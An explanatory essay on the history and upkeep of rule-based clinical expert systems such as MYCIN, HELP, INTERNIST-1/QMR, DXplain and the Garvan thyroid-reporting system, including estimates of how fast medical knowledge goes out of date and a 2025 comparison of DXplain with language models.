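# Clinical expert systems after deployment, and what their record implies for learned medical AI

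## What clinical expert systems are and how they came into use

A clinical expert system is a computer program that applies written medical knowledge to the facts about one patient and gives a clinician a diagnosis, a warning or a recommendation. It is one kind of clinical decision support, a wider term for software that advises, warns or reminds clinicians about a particular patient. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces computerized decision support back to the 1970s, when the systems were time-consuming, connected poorly with other systems and often stayed inside universities. Clinicians now encounter such software mainly through the electronic health record, the computer system that holds patients' data.

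These programs need upkeep for as long as anyone uses them, because drugs change, laboratories replace their machines, and the people who wrote the rules move to other jobs. Upkeep means all the work needed after deployment to keep a system correct, connected and in use.

### How a rule-based system works

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base stores the medical knowledge, often as rules of the form "if A and B are true, conclude C". The inference engine is a separate program that applies those rules to a patient's data and produces the advice. The builders of MYCIN, an early expert system at Stanford University, kept the rules apart from the procedures that used them so that they could change medical rules and test the changes quickly. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the first chapter of a 1984 book on the project edited by Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe,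 describes this decision.

Potassium makes a good example, because a high level in the blood can disturb the rhythm of the heart and some drugs push the level higher. A rule in plain English might read:

> IF a new blood potassium result is above the limit, AND the patient is taking a potassium supplement or a diuretic that makes the body retain potassium, THEN warn the pharmacist.

*Computerized Alert System Use in Clinical Medicine* (Gardner, Clemmer and colleagues, 1979) describes checks of this sort at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City. If the laboratory there measures a potassium of 6.2 milliequivalents per litre, its computer sends the verified result to the hospital's central computer, which stores it in the patient's record. Storing the result triggers every rule that refers to potassium. For the rule above, the program finds that 6.2 exceeds the limit and then searches the patient's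 medication list. If it finds one of the listed drugs, it warns the pharmacist. Otherwise this rule produces no warning, although another rule may, because 6.2 is dangerous by itself. By the late 1990s, a result of 6.2 sent an alert to the nurse's pager, according to *The HELP Hospital Information System* (Gardner, Pryor and Warner, 1999).

Even this one rule needs maintenance. Somebody has to keep the limit in line with current medical opinion, add new drugs to the list, and make sure laboratory results still arrive under the code the rule uses. A pharmacist also has to be there to read the message.

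Programmers call this kind of reasoning, from the data to a conclusion, forward chaining. Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion and works back to the data that would confirm it or rule it out. In the best-known medical program, the doctor supplied any of these data that were missing.

### MYCIN: a program for doctors to consult

MYCIN gave advice on choosing antibiotics. Work on it began in the spring of 1972, as Buchanan and Shortliffe record in the *Preface* to their book. The group first considered a monitor to check doctors' prescriptions and warn of unsuitable antibiotics, but this would have needed data from three separate Stanford computers, in the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and the bacteriology laboratory. A consultation program, into which a doctor typed the facts, avoided having to link them, at least in the short term.

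van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, explains how a consultation went. The program took up a goal, such as the identity of an organism, and retrieved the rules whose conclusions bore on it. One of its roughly 500 rules concerned an organism that is gram-negative (a staining result), rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to live without oxygen). If all three conditions held, there was "suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.6, that the organism was bacteroides. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. MYCIN took the least certain of the three conditions as the certainty of the whole set and weakened the conclusion to match.

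When no rule could supply a missing fact, the system displayed a question on the screen. The doctor might answer fifty or more questions before the system recommended a drug, a dose calculated from the patient's weight, and the number of days to give it. At any question, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind it.

MYCIN's advice compared well with that of specialists. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared prescriptions for ten difficult cases of meningitis from MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, three less senior people and the doctors who had treated the patients. Eight specialists from other institutions rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one prescriber was a computer program. They found MYCIN's choices acceptable in 65% of their ratings, against an average of 55.5% for the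 five faculty specialists and 62.5% for the best of them. Ten cases is a small sample, but it would be hard to blame the quality of the advice for what happened to MYCIN next.

Doctors never used MYCIN routinely in patient care. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a later chapter of the 1984 book, gives the developers' reasons, most of which are mundane. Most physicians seemed satisfied with the way they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. The doctor would have had to type in those results because the team had put off linking the computers in the early 1970s. On a busy machine, the session could take 30 minutes or an hour.

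These reasons were predictions about how doctors would react. The team expected doctors to reject MYCIN and so did not install it, which means its history is not evidence that doctors tried an expert system and turned it down. Other reasons had to do with the team itself. Two of its infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford just when the knowledge base needed to expand to other areas of infection. Money for that work was hard to find once the program was large and competent. The researchers had also lost interest in installing MYCIN and wanted to work on its scientific shortcomings in a new setting.

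MYCIN's developers had stopped work on the program by late 1978. Yu and colleagues had counted frequent updating among the causes of its strong performance. Over the next five years, a new generation of cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics, changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN's drug knowledge fell badly out of date. This growing gap between a system's stored knowledge and current medical knowledge is called knowledge decay, and in MYCIN's case it happened before the program had any routine users.

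The same group designed its next program, ONCOCIN, around the working day of a clinic. ONCOCIN helped doctors at Stanford give chemotherapy under experimental treatment plans, and it went into limited use in May 1981. Doctors spent five to seven minutes at the terminal, filling in a form they would otherwise have completed by hand. Most of the rules came from the written plans and could be checked against them.

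### HELP: alerts inside the hospital's records

HELP, short for Health Evaluation through Logical Processing, took the other form. Its makers at LDS Hospital trace it to an episode in the intensive care unit for heart surgery patients. The unit's computer had turned on a yellow light to signal an abnormal trend, but the nurse could not interpret the display and was retaking the patient's blood pressure by hand. Homer Warner, one of the system's founders, reviewed the data with two surgeons, and they concluded that the patient was developing a cardiac tamponade, in which fluid presses on the heart. The patient went back to the operating room. Warner's team wanted the computer to recognize the same pattern in future, so that a nurse would not have to work it out from the data.

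The result was a set of rules that ran whenever new data entered the record. *The HELP System* (Pryor, Gardner and colleagues, 1983) points out that physicians did not have to type in the data or request an opinion. By then 2,147 rule modules were in operation, and the most widely used dealt with electrocardiograms, blood gases, drugs, X-rays and laboratory results. Some rules ran on a schedule. If a patient was taking both a potassium supplement and a diuretic that retains potassium, the program could check at intervals whether anyone had ordered a blood test, and remind the doctor if nobody had.

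Gardner, Clemmer and colleagues describe how staff responded to one alert. A woman of 62 arrived in the emergency department confused, vomiting and unsteady. Staff drew blood at 18:35, and at 19:20 HELP received the result, a dangerously low sodium of 110. A nurse saw the alert at 19:30 and went to the department, where the chart recorded a stroke and no laboratory work. The physician learned of the result at 19:45, was surprised, and changed the diagnosis. Saline treatment began 45 minutes after the alert appeared, and the patient later went home with a normal sodium.

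That case was chosen to show the system at its best, but there was also a randomized trial. Nurses checked each alert and then randomly assigned the patient to one of two groups. For the alert group, they told the doctor or nurse at once and put a short treatment guide in the chart. For the control group, staff found the result in the usual way. Patients with metabolic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood, received their first treatment after an average of 3.6 hours in the alert group and 6.7 hours in the control group. Doctors took no action in 9.3% of the alert cases and 30.8% of the controls. The true effect may have been larger, because the same doctors treated both groups and could apply what they learned from the alerts to the control patients. But the trial tested an alert together with a nurse who had confirmed it and gone to find the doctor, so it gives little evidence of what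 a message on a screen would have achieved alone.

The drug alerts also went through a person, in this case a pharmacist. Between 1975 and 1979, HELP checked the prescriptions of 100,317 patients and produced suggestions for 3,138 of them. Doctors changed the treatment of 2,316, or about 74%. For life-threatening alerts in the year to June 1982, Pryor and colleagues put the figure at 94%. The 1979 paper attributes the doctors' response to the pharmacist speaking to them in person and to the small number of false alarms, which was possible because the program could draw on so much of the patient's record. Hospitals that later sent large numbers of warnings straight to doctors' screens ran into alert fatigue, in which doctors pay less attention to alerts because they see many of little use.

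Most of these figures come from the people who built HELP, who had reason to want it to succeed. Its continued use is firmer evidence. The system was still running at LDS Hospital in 1998, more than 25 years after it was installed. But it spread slowly within Intermountain Health Care, the group LDS Hospital belonged to. A second hospital in the group received it only in 1989, and nine had it by 1998. The group put a manager with an accounting background in charge at the second hospital, and within a year the system there had begun to look like billing software. The group later gave such posts to specialists in medical computing, most of them physicians.

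### The assessment of 1987

Fifteen years after work on MYCIN began, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) asked in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* why the promised revolution had not arrived. They wrote that few if any programs had an active role as consultants to physicians. Rule-based systems had begun with medical problems, but nearly all their successes were in other tasks, such as tracing faults on telephone lines, planning maintenance at power stations and configuring computers.

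They explained this partly by saying that those tasks are limited and that mistakes in them matter less. A telephone company can tolerate a missed fault more easily than a hospital can tolerate a wrong diagnosis in a very sick patient. They doubted that rules could capture internal medicine at all, because it is so broad. They added that rules record what experts do but not why, and that the program has no overall diagnostic strategy to guide it from one rule to the next.

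Their most important objection for upkeep is about how rules interact. Van Melle had presented each MYCIN rule as a self-contained piece of knowledge that an expert could add, change or delete without drastically affecting the rest. Schwartz and colleagues replied, in effect, that this independence is partly an illusion. They argued that an author has to anticipate how each rule will act in combination with every other, and that as a system grows, new knowledge often interferes with old in ways that are unexpected and hard to repair. Both descriptions can be true, because a rule can be easy to edit even when it is hard to know everything the edit will do. The disagreement is about the size of the system and how far the conclusions of one rule feed into others.

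They allowed narrow exceptions in medicine for the evaluation of lung function tests and the interpretation of electrophoresis, a laboratory method for separating proteins. Their essay does not discuss HELP, but their explanation fits it fairly well. Most of HELP's modules answered one small question about one kind of result, and a wrong alert usually reached a nurse or pharmacist before it could affect treatment. The more ambitious diagnostic programs lacked this protection. Among them was INTERNIST-1, which compared a patient's findings with stored profiles of diseases.

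### Systems whose rules nobody wrote

A learned system gets its behaviour from data. Its developers collect past records, usually with the outcome attached, and a fitting procedure adjusts a model's numbers until its outputs match those records as closely as possible. Nobody writes a rule that begins "if potassium is above the limit". In a small model, a developer can read off the weight given to potassium, but that weight means little without the other weights and knowledge of the patients who supplied the data. In a large model, there may be no identifiable part that stores what the model learned about potassium.

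When medical opinion changes, the maintainer of a rule-based system can find the relevant rule and rewrite it, at the risk of the side effects that Schwartz and colleagues described. A learned system has no such rule to edit, so its maintainer usually refits the model on different data or puts a written rule around it, then tests the whole system.

The two kinds have never been perfectly separate. Some of HELP's modules used Bayes' formula, which revises a probability in the light of new evidence, with frequencies for the hospital's own patients. One module estimated the chance that a chest X-ray would show fluid around the lungs, starting from 1%. Doctors gave chest pain as the reason for the X-ray in 2.2% of patients who had fluid and 7.0% of those who did not. For a patient with chest pain the estimate therefore becomes

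(0.01 × 0.022) ÷ (0.01 × 0.022 + 0.99 × 0.070) ≈ 0.003,

or about 0.3%. Data supplied the numbers, yet each one stood on a labelled line where a doctor could find it and change it. They also described patients at LDS Hospital, and another hospital would have had to check them against its own.

Warner (1978) warned that maintaining such a complex system could become overwhelming, and that the opinions of today's experts might not be the best basis for tomorrow's decisions. Both concerns apply whether a person supplied the system's knowledge or an algorithm learned it from data. Comparing the two kinds of system requires asking the same questions about each: what changed after deployment, who noticed, how clinicians responded, who paid for upkeep and who was responsible.

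According to HELP's published history, federal health agencies, the hospital's foundation and Intermountain Health Care paid for the system's development and evaluation. Few hospitals could count on this mixture of research and operating money. HELP's designers wanted medical experts to control the modules they were responsible for. Under that arrangement, the experts should update the rules, but it remains unclear who is accountable to the patient when a rule is wrong.

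## INTERNIST-1 and QMR: keeping medical knowledge current

From the early 1970s into the 1990s, a group at the University of Pittsburgh maintained a large base of diagnostic knowledge, first for INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis across all of internal medicine, and then for its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR). The group recorded how much work it took to keep the knowledge up to date. Its figures can be used to estimate how fast a program's stored knowledge goes out of date, as MYCIN's did, and how much work it takes to prevent that.

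The project began with Jack Myers, a celebrated diagnostician who stepped down as Pittsburgh's chairman of medicine in 1970. Myers writes in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that he turned to computers because internal medicine had become too large for any one person to know, and because busy doctors often failed to think of the right diagnosis even when they knew the relevant facts. Randolph Miller, who joined the project as a medical student in 1973, recalls in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010) that Myers said a doctor could still master all the established knowledge in the field around 1940.

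Myers talked through dozens of published cases, explaining each step of his reasoning, and Harry Pople, a computer scientist, wrote a program to imitate it. The first version worked from anatomy and the mechanisms of disease, but it was slow and often got stuck in loops. They replaced it with a much simpler program that scored a set of disease descriptions, called profiles, against a patient's findings.

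### What a disease profile contained

A profile listed the findings that doctors had reported in patients with one disease. These included symptoms, physical signs, laboratory results and facts such as age or drinking habits. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, explain the two numbers that went with each finding. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly the finding points to the disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. The profile for alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by drinking, includes these lines:

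| Finding | Evoking strength | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic alcoholism | 2 | 4 |
| Fever | 0 | 4 |
| Jaundice | 1 | 3 |
| Mallory bodies (clumps of protein in liver cells, seen in a biopsy) | 3 | 3 |

Most patients with alcoholic hepatitis have a fever, so fever has a frequency of 4 for that disease. Its evoking strength is 0 because so many illnesses cause fever that it hardly helps a doctor choose between them. Only about half of patients with alcoholic hepatitis have Mallory bodies, but the disease is the most common cause of them.

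To rank diseases, the program converted these numbers into points. Evoking strengths of 0 to 5 earned 1, 4, 10, 20, 40 and 80 points. A patient with all four findings in the table would score 10 + 1 + 4 + 20 = 35 for alcoholic hepatitis. The program then subtracted points for findings that the disease usually causes but the patient did not have. Recent vomiting has a frequency of 4 in this profile, so a patient who had not vomited would lose 15 points and end up with 20.

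The program also subtracted 2 to 40 points from a disease's score for each finding the disease could not explain. The size of the deduction depended on a third number, the finding's import, which rated how much it needed explaining regardless of the disease. The program settled on a diagnosis once the leading disease was far enough ahead of its nearest competitor. According to Myers, the developers based the required lead on the 80 points given for a finding that practically proves one disease.

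Myers explains that if a disease's profile did not list a finding, the program had to treat the finding as one the disease never caused, so an omission counted against the correct diagnosis. Suppose researchers discover that a disease is the most common cause of some important sign, with an evoking strength of 3 and an import of 4. If nobody has updated the profile, the disease loses 20 points when a patient has the sign, instead of gaining 20. That 40-point difference is half the lead the program needed, and the doctor using the program would see no indication of the error.

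A disease with no profile could not appear in the results. Van Ginneken (1999), in *Diagnostic Support*, points out that a doctor who sees a list of diagnoses without disease A cannot easily tell whether the program rejected A or could not consider it.

In the 1982 paper, the developers tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The program did about as well as the patients' own hospital doctors and worse than the experts who had discussed the cases at conferences. The developers chose only cases whose diagnoses had profiles in the program, which made the test easier than ordinary practice. Even so, they judged the program too unreliable for clinical use.

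### Building and revising the profiles

Myers had a photographic memory and a national reputation, but he did not want the knowledge base to depend on his opinion, so he took the published literature as the standard. A finding went into a profile only if two separate groups of doctors had reported it from patients they had seen themselves. The main exception was evoking strengths, which came mostly from the judgement of Myers and other senior clinicians.

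Most of the contributors were volunteers, such as senior medical students and trainee doctors. A contributor picked a disease without a profile, read the textbooks, then went through 50 to 250 journal articles. This usually took two to four weeks of full-time work. The contributor listed the findings in the program's standard vocabulary and asked specialists about any contradictions. The draft had 85 findings on average, with links to eight to ten related disorders. The whole team then reviewed it in a seminar led by Myers.

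To test whether other people could write disease profiles without Myers present, the group sent instructions and the same 109 articles to clinical experts at seven distant sites. Each expert wrote a profile for perinephric abscess, a collection of pus around the kidney. The profiles were very similar, which is good evidence that trained readers take much the same facts from a given set of articles. It is weaker evidence that they would have collected the same articles, and the test covered only one disease.

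Once a profile was in the knowledge base, looking after it became nearly daily work. Miller's account includes four main kinds of check:

- **Gaps.** Maintainers compared a new profile with those of similar diseases. If the profile for tuberculosis throughout the body included findings in the urinary tract and the one for a widespread yeast infection did not, somebody went back to the library to find out whether the difference was real.
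- **Missed diagnoses.** When the program got a case wrong and a biopsy, autopsy or other firm evidence had established the answer, Myers carried out what the team called an "autopsy on the system". He changed the profile only if the literature supported the change. He would not adjust it just to make the program pass.
- **Old cases.** The team stored its test cases, which numbered about 2,000 over the first two decades. Every two to three years, it reran the whole set of textbook cases to make sure that changes made in the meantime had not spoiled earlier results. Programmers call this a regression test.
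- **Full reviews.** Every five to ten years, or sooner if important new information appeared, somebody reviewed the literature on a disease again from the beginning.

The full reviews could catch outdated profiles, which rerunning stored cases could not. A stored case keeps its old findings and its old answer, so an unchanged profile will keep passing its test even as medical knowledge changes. For example, when doctors first recognized Legionnaires' disease in 1976–77, the literature held only isolated case reports, and the first profile had to draw on those. By 1979–80, hospitals had published larger series of patients that described the disease more reliably, and Myers rewrote the profile from scratch in 1980.

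By 1982 the knowledge base had taken 15 person-years to build and covered just over 500 diseases. By 2010 the total had reached about 50 person-years, but QMR covered only a little over 600 diseases. If the two totals count the same kinds of work, about 70% of the effort came after 1982, when most of the disease profiles already existed. Some of that later work added new diseases and findings, so not all of it was upkeep.

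Even 50 person-years looks small compared with the work the group's own timetable required. If reviewing a profile took as long as writing it had, two to four weeks, reviewing 600 profiles would take 25 to 50 person-years at 48 working weeks a year. Doing this over five to ten years would require between two and a half and ten people working full time. The project cannot have had this much labour for long, so either later reviews went much faster or many profiles went unreviewed for longer than they should have.

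In the mid-1980s, Pople began work on a more ambitious successor, CADUCEUS, designed to account for where in the body a disease occurred, how severe it was and how it developed over time. Few published articles described diseases in this way. Myers told his colleagues that he had already spent a person-decade on the existing knowledge base and that the new one would take a person-century, which he did not have. He and Miller instead kept the existing disease profiles and wrote a new program that used them.

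### How quickly medical knowledge changes

From this experience, Miller estimates that the known findings for a typical disease change by about 1 to 3% a year. Knowledge of treatments changes much faster. Miller estimates that half the list of available drugs and preferred therapies changes over a period "on the order of a few years".

These rates allow a rough calculation of what ten years without any upkeep would do. If a share *r* of the findings changes each year, the share that has changed after *t* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*. Over ten years this gives:

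- at 1% a year: 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10% of findings
- at 3% a year: 1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26% of findings

For treatments with a half-life of *h* years, the share is 1 − (1/2)^(*t*/*h*). Miller does not give an exact half-life, so four years is only an illustration:

- 1 − (1/2)^(10/4) ≈ 82% of treatment knowledge

A half-life of three years would raise the last figure to 90%, and one of five years would lower it to 75%. All of these figures are based on a constant rate of change and an equal chance that any item will change in a given year. An item counts once however many times it changes, a small correction counts the same as a dangerous error, and new diseases are left out. Real knowledge bases will not follow the formula closely, but the gap between findings and treatments is too wide for these simplifications to explain.

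Differences in how quickly medical knowledge changes help explain why the Pittsburgh knowledge base lasted and MYCIN's did not. INTERNIST-1 mostly stored information about what diseases do to untreated patients, whereas MYCIN gave advice about drugs. Miller concludes that a project should choose a subject whose knowledge changes slowly enough for its resources. An attempt in the 1970s to build a detailed, up-to-date knowledge base on hepatitis ran into difficulty because experts at the forefront of the field disagreed and their theories kept changing.

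Miller's estimate can be compared with one direct measurement, from Giuse, Giuse and Miller (1995), *Evaluation of Long-Term Maintenance of a Large Medical Knowledge Base*. Five physicians who had not built the original knowledge base updated 15 QMR profiles. A review group then corrected their work, and the researchers compared the old and new versions. The updates affected 16% of all entries, and up to 95% of the entries in a single profile.

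At 3% a year, 16% of findings would change in about 6 years, and at 1% in about 17. The measurement therefore fits the yearly estimate if the profiles had typically gone 6 to 17 years without a thorough revision. That is plausible for a project that wrote its first profiles in 1973–74 and meant to review each one every five to ten years. But Miller worked on the study and drew on the same decades of maintenance for the estimate, so the two figures are not independent.

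The 16% is also an imperfect measure of decay. Giuse and colleagues counted new entries as changes. New evidence was the main reason for changing an entry, but the physicians cited articles from as far back as 1944, so some of their changes may have repaired old omissions. The two most common changes were revising a finding's frequency and adding a new entry. A revised frequency could matter very little. Under the 1982 scoring, raising it from 3 to 4 would take only 8 more points off a disease's score when a patient lacked the finding. An omitted finding could affect the score far more.

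For planning upkeep, the 95% figure may be more useful than the average. A few profiles can need almost complete rewriting while others need hardly any work, so reviewers who follow a fixed timetable will reach some profiles too late. Laboratory findings may be the best place to start, since in the study they changed much more often than symptoms, physical signs or facts from the patient's history. Miller likewise names immunological, genetic and imaging tests as the fastest-changing part of the knowledge base.

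### Why QMR faded

INTERNIST-1 had the same practical problems as MYCIN, but worse. A consultation took 60 to 90 minutes, and the doctor had to translate the case into the program's fixed vocabulary, type it in and wait. Users also needed an account on a computer at Stanford, available only to people supported by a federal research grant. The program also took over the whole diagnosis, although Miller observes that most doctors keep some diagnostic ability even when a case is hard.

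QMR, which Miller began writing for personal computers in the 1980s, let doctors ask smaller questions and get answers in seconds or minutes. They could look up which diseases resemble gout, or check a diagnosis they already had in mind. They could also enter a few puzzling findings together. For example, fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and anaemia produced 135 ranked possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top. Miller could change the program this much without rebuilding the medical knowledge because the team had always kept the two separate.

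Paying for upkeep was harder. Miller writes that research agencies will no longer fund a project once it has moved from innovation to "ongoing development", but maintenance has to continue for as long as anyone uses the program. For a while, the Pittsburgh group could present maintenance as a research subject. A federal grant supported its studies of how to build and maintain medical knowledge bases from 1987 to January 1994, including the 1995 study. In the application in the NIH grant record for 1991, the group warned that the future of medical expert systems would be "bleak" without more efficient methods.

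In Miller's view, a mature program has three ways to survive: support from its home institution, free distribution with small maintenance fees, or sale through a company. QMR was sold commercially. Fred Masarie, one of its programmers, left the university in 1990 to form a company, and First Databank, part of the Hearst Corporation, bought it a year or two later. Customers now paid for upkeep directly, and a product notice from the period, *Quick Medical Reference (QMR) 100LX*, lists the program at $645 and annual updates at $275. A medical journal's *Software Reviews* (1997) rated a $495 version "Marginal to good". First Databank stopped selling QMR in the early 2000s.

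Miller suspects that poor training was to blame. Before the sale, the team had given free copies to physicians who attended tutorials lasting three half-days at meetings of the American College of Physicians. The physicians arrived with mistaken ideas about what the program could do, and an hour's lecture did not correct them. Only those who worked through their own problems with an experienced user beside them kept using it. Miller believes that First Databank's customers did not get enough of this help. This is a hypothesis, and Miller is not a neutral judge because he designed the program.

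Van Ginneken put more weight on the lack of any connection to patients' records. Doctors had to enter information already on file elsewhere, and they would open the program only if they doubted their own diagnosis, so those who were confidently wrong would not consult it. Van Ginneken also thought that research groups rarely had the resources to maintain a knowledge base beyond an experiment, and that professional organizations should take over the medical content while others looked after the software. Researchers had already turned to neural networks, which learn from examples, hoping they would need less upkeep. In diagnosis, however, the networks could not explain their answers well enough to satisfy doctors.

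### DXplain: a similar program that lasted

DXplain also relied on manual data entry but survived, which suggests that manual entry alone is not enough to end a diagnostic program. The Laboratory of Computer Science at Massachusetts General Hospital began developing it in 1984 and released a first version covering about 500 diseases in 1986. Its disease profiles resemble those of INTERNIST-1, with one number for how often a disease causes a finding and another for how strongly the finding suggests the disease. DXplain also stores a rough estimate of how common each disease is. It moved from dial-up networks to personal computers and then to the web, and by 2024 it had more than 2,680 disease profiles.

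The hospital still owns DXplain, sells annual licences to hospitals and medical schools, and revises the program in response to users' comments. QMR's owners also charged for updates, so an annual fee cannot fully explain why DXplain has lasted. It has probably lasted because it stayed with the laboratory that wrote it, which has maintained both the medical content and the software. Van Ginneken recommended dividing that work. Two programs are too few to show which arrangement is better, but DXplain shows that a knowledge base of this kind can last a long time when an institution supports it.

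In 2024, DXplain's developers tested it against two language models, ChatGPT (version 4) and Gemini 1.5. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, used 36 difficult, unpublished cases, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Six physicians marked the findings in the case notes, and two members of the team translated those findings into DXplain's vocabulary. The language models received the case notes as written. Each system produced 25 possible diagnoses.

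With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 26 cases (72%), ChatGPT in 23 (64%) and Gemini in 21 (58%). Without laboratory results, the figures were 56%, 42% and 39%. None of these differences was statistically significant. These results suggest that a hand-built knowledge base with four decades of work behind it performed about as well as two general-purpose models not designed for diagnosis. Both models have since had several successors.

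Later models have had mixed results on a related task. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which language models were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the possible diagnoses beforehand. The 21 models included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, according to *LLMs Fall Short on Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. The study does not show how DXplain would compare with them.

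The 2025 comparison also reveals little about keeping knowledge current. The developers had received the 36 cases more than 20 years earlier, so a system with badly outdated knowledge could have done well on them. The most useful evidence on upkeep comes from the nine cases DXplain missed. It missed some because the findings were vague or contradictory. In one, however, the profile for cryoglobulinemia, a disorder of proteins in the blood, did not list an abnormal protein that the patient had. Myers had warned of this kind of omission in the 1980s. In another, a patient with a tear in the wall of the aorta had suffered chest pain for three weeks, and DXplain's profile counted such a long history too heavily against the correct diagnosis.

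One or both of the language models listed the right diagnosis in six of the nine cases. Feldman and colleagues suggest using the models to help maintain DXplain. When a model lists a correct diagnosis that DXplain missed, the developers could ask it for supporting reasons and look for the error in the profile. They also list automated updating as an advantage of language models, although whether a model's medical knowledge stays current is a separate problem. These models sometimes produce made-up facts, so someone would still have to find the published evidence before changing an entry, as Myers required of his students.

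## Laboratory reporting in Sydney: the cost of maintaining rules

The Pittsburgh group spent much of its maintenance effort reading the medical literature. A group at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research, part of St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, worked on a fairly stable subject, the interpretation of thyroid blood tests, but its rules interfered with one another. In response, the group developed a new way of storing rules, which a company later sold to laboratories in many countries. The company's records suggest that upkeep takes a few hours a year, whereas the Pittsburgh group needed many person-years.

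### GARVAN-ES1 and the problem of interacting rules

The Garvan group's program, GARVAN-ES1, went into routine use in 1984. It added comments to laboratory reports to help general practitioners understand the results. Richards (2009) notes in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* that Bruce Buchanan, one of MYCIN's builders, counted it among the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use. It grew to about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses and produced some 6,000 interpretations a year. Paul Compton, who helped develop the program, and his coauthor Gaines write in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that by then it had become difficult to maintain.

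A simplified example shows the difficulty. Thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) stimulates the thyroid gland, so a high level usually means that the gland is underactive. Rule A adds that comment to the report whenever TSH is high. The laboratory then sees a very sick patient for whom the comment is wrong, because severe illness can itself disturb thyroid results. An expert adds rule B for sick patients with a high TSH. Both rules now apply to this patient, so the expert also has to add "and the patient is not sick" to rule A. But that change may remove correct comments for other sick patients, and it may affect a third rule that uses rule A's conclusion.

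Each new rule in a knowledge base can conflict with any rule already there, so the checking grows with the number of rules. The 651st rule could conflict with any of 650 others, and although most will be unrelated to it, somebody has to find out which ones matter. Schwartz and colleagues made this objection to rule-based systems in 1987, and experience with GARVAN-ES1 supports it. Its maintainers could add about two rules a day, even though the system covered only one small area of medicine.

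Compton and Jansen argued in 1990 that rules are hard to maintain because of how experts explain their decisions. Experts never report how they reach a decision, they argued, but justify why it is correct, and the justification depends on the situation. A pathologist who explains a comment by saying "because the TSH is high" may be right about that patient but may also be assuming that the patient is otherwise well. If a programmer turns the remark into a rule for every patient, the rule can be wrong for those who have other illnesses.

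The rules also needed continual maintenance when the subject was stable. *Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999) cites a 1989 account by Compton and colleagues of an expert system that always needed one more essential change. Outdated knowledge cannot explain this. The rules were incomplete from the start, and new patients kept revealing gaps in them.

### How ripple-down rules work

Compton and Jansen's solution was to store each correction with the situation that prompted it. In a set of ripple-down rules, the expert corrects a wrong answer by attaching an exception to the rule that gave it, without editing the rule itself. The program considers the exception only when that rule applies.

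Gaines and Compton give an example from a rebuilt version of GARVAN-ES1. It involves two more measurements: T3, a thyroid hormone, and the free thyroxine index (FTI), an estimate of how much of another thyroid hormone is available to the body. The diagnoses have numbers from 00 to 60. The relevant rules, in plain English, are:

Rule 0 assigns conclusion 00 (no thyroid disorder) to every patient. Rule 2, an exception to rule 0, assigns conclusion 32 if T3 and FTI are both low. Rule 25, an exception to rule 2, assigns conclusion 11 if TSH is high.

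A new patient, case 41, has low T3, low FTI and high TSH. Rules 0, 2 and 25 apply in turn, and the program gives the conclusion of the last one, which is 11. The expert reads the report and decides that the correct diagnosis is 15.

The program has kept the case that led to rule 25, and it now shows the expert that case beside the new one. A case kept this way is called a cornerstone case.

| | Stored patient (case 25) | New patient (case 41) |
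|---|---|---|
| T3 | Low | Low |
| FTI | Low | Low |
| TSH | High | High |
| Borderline TSH entry | Missing | High |
| Sick | No | Yes |
| Ovulatory | Yes | No |
| Correct diagnosis | 11 | 15 |

The new exception has to cover the new patient and leave the stored patient alone, so the expert must build it from the differences between them. There are three here, and the expert chose sickness:

> Rule 41, an exception to rule 25: IF the patient is sick, conclude 15.

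The stored patient was not sick and still gets diagnosis 11. Because the condition "the patient is sick" was added as an exception to rule 25, it can affect only patients with low T3, low FTI and high TSH, and the expert did not have to look at any other rules. As an ordinary rule, the condition would be too broad, since it would give diagnosis 15 to every sick patient the laboratory tested.

Gaines and Compton point out that ripple-down rules can express exactly what ordinary rules can. The advantage of ripple-down rules is that a new rule can change the result only for patients whom one existing rule was already handling, however large the knowledge base becomes.

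This does not guarantee that the change is right for all of those patients. In the scheme Richards describes, the program stores the case that prompted each rule, but not the case of every patient the rule later handled correctly. An earlier patient who was sick and correctly received diagnosis 11 might not be among the stored cases, and a similar patient would now receive diagnosis 15. Someone would then have to notice the error and add another exception.

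The method can also require the same correction more than once. In Richards's example, one rule recognizes a frog by its croak and another by its diet of flies, so a toad that croaks and eats flies needs two exceptions. Simulations and experience suggest that such repetition is usually limited, and the commercial software can add the duplicate exceptions automatically. The rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 had about 550 rules instead of 650, and the rules were simpler. Gaines and Compton report that the group added ten rules an hour, up from two a day. Over an eight-hour day that would be a fortyfold increase, although the group had already worked through the same material when it built the original system.

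Gaines and Compton also wrote an algorithm that produces ripple-down rules from a database of past cases. They suggested that experts write the first rules, while data are scarce and nobody is sure which facts matter, and that the algorithm do more of the work later. The algorithm can use only the facts already in the database, but an expert who finds two patients with identical entries and different diagnoses can add a new kind of fact to tell them apart.

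### PEIRS and the loss of its host system

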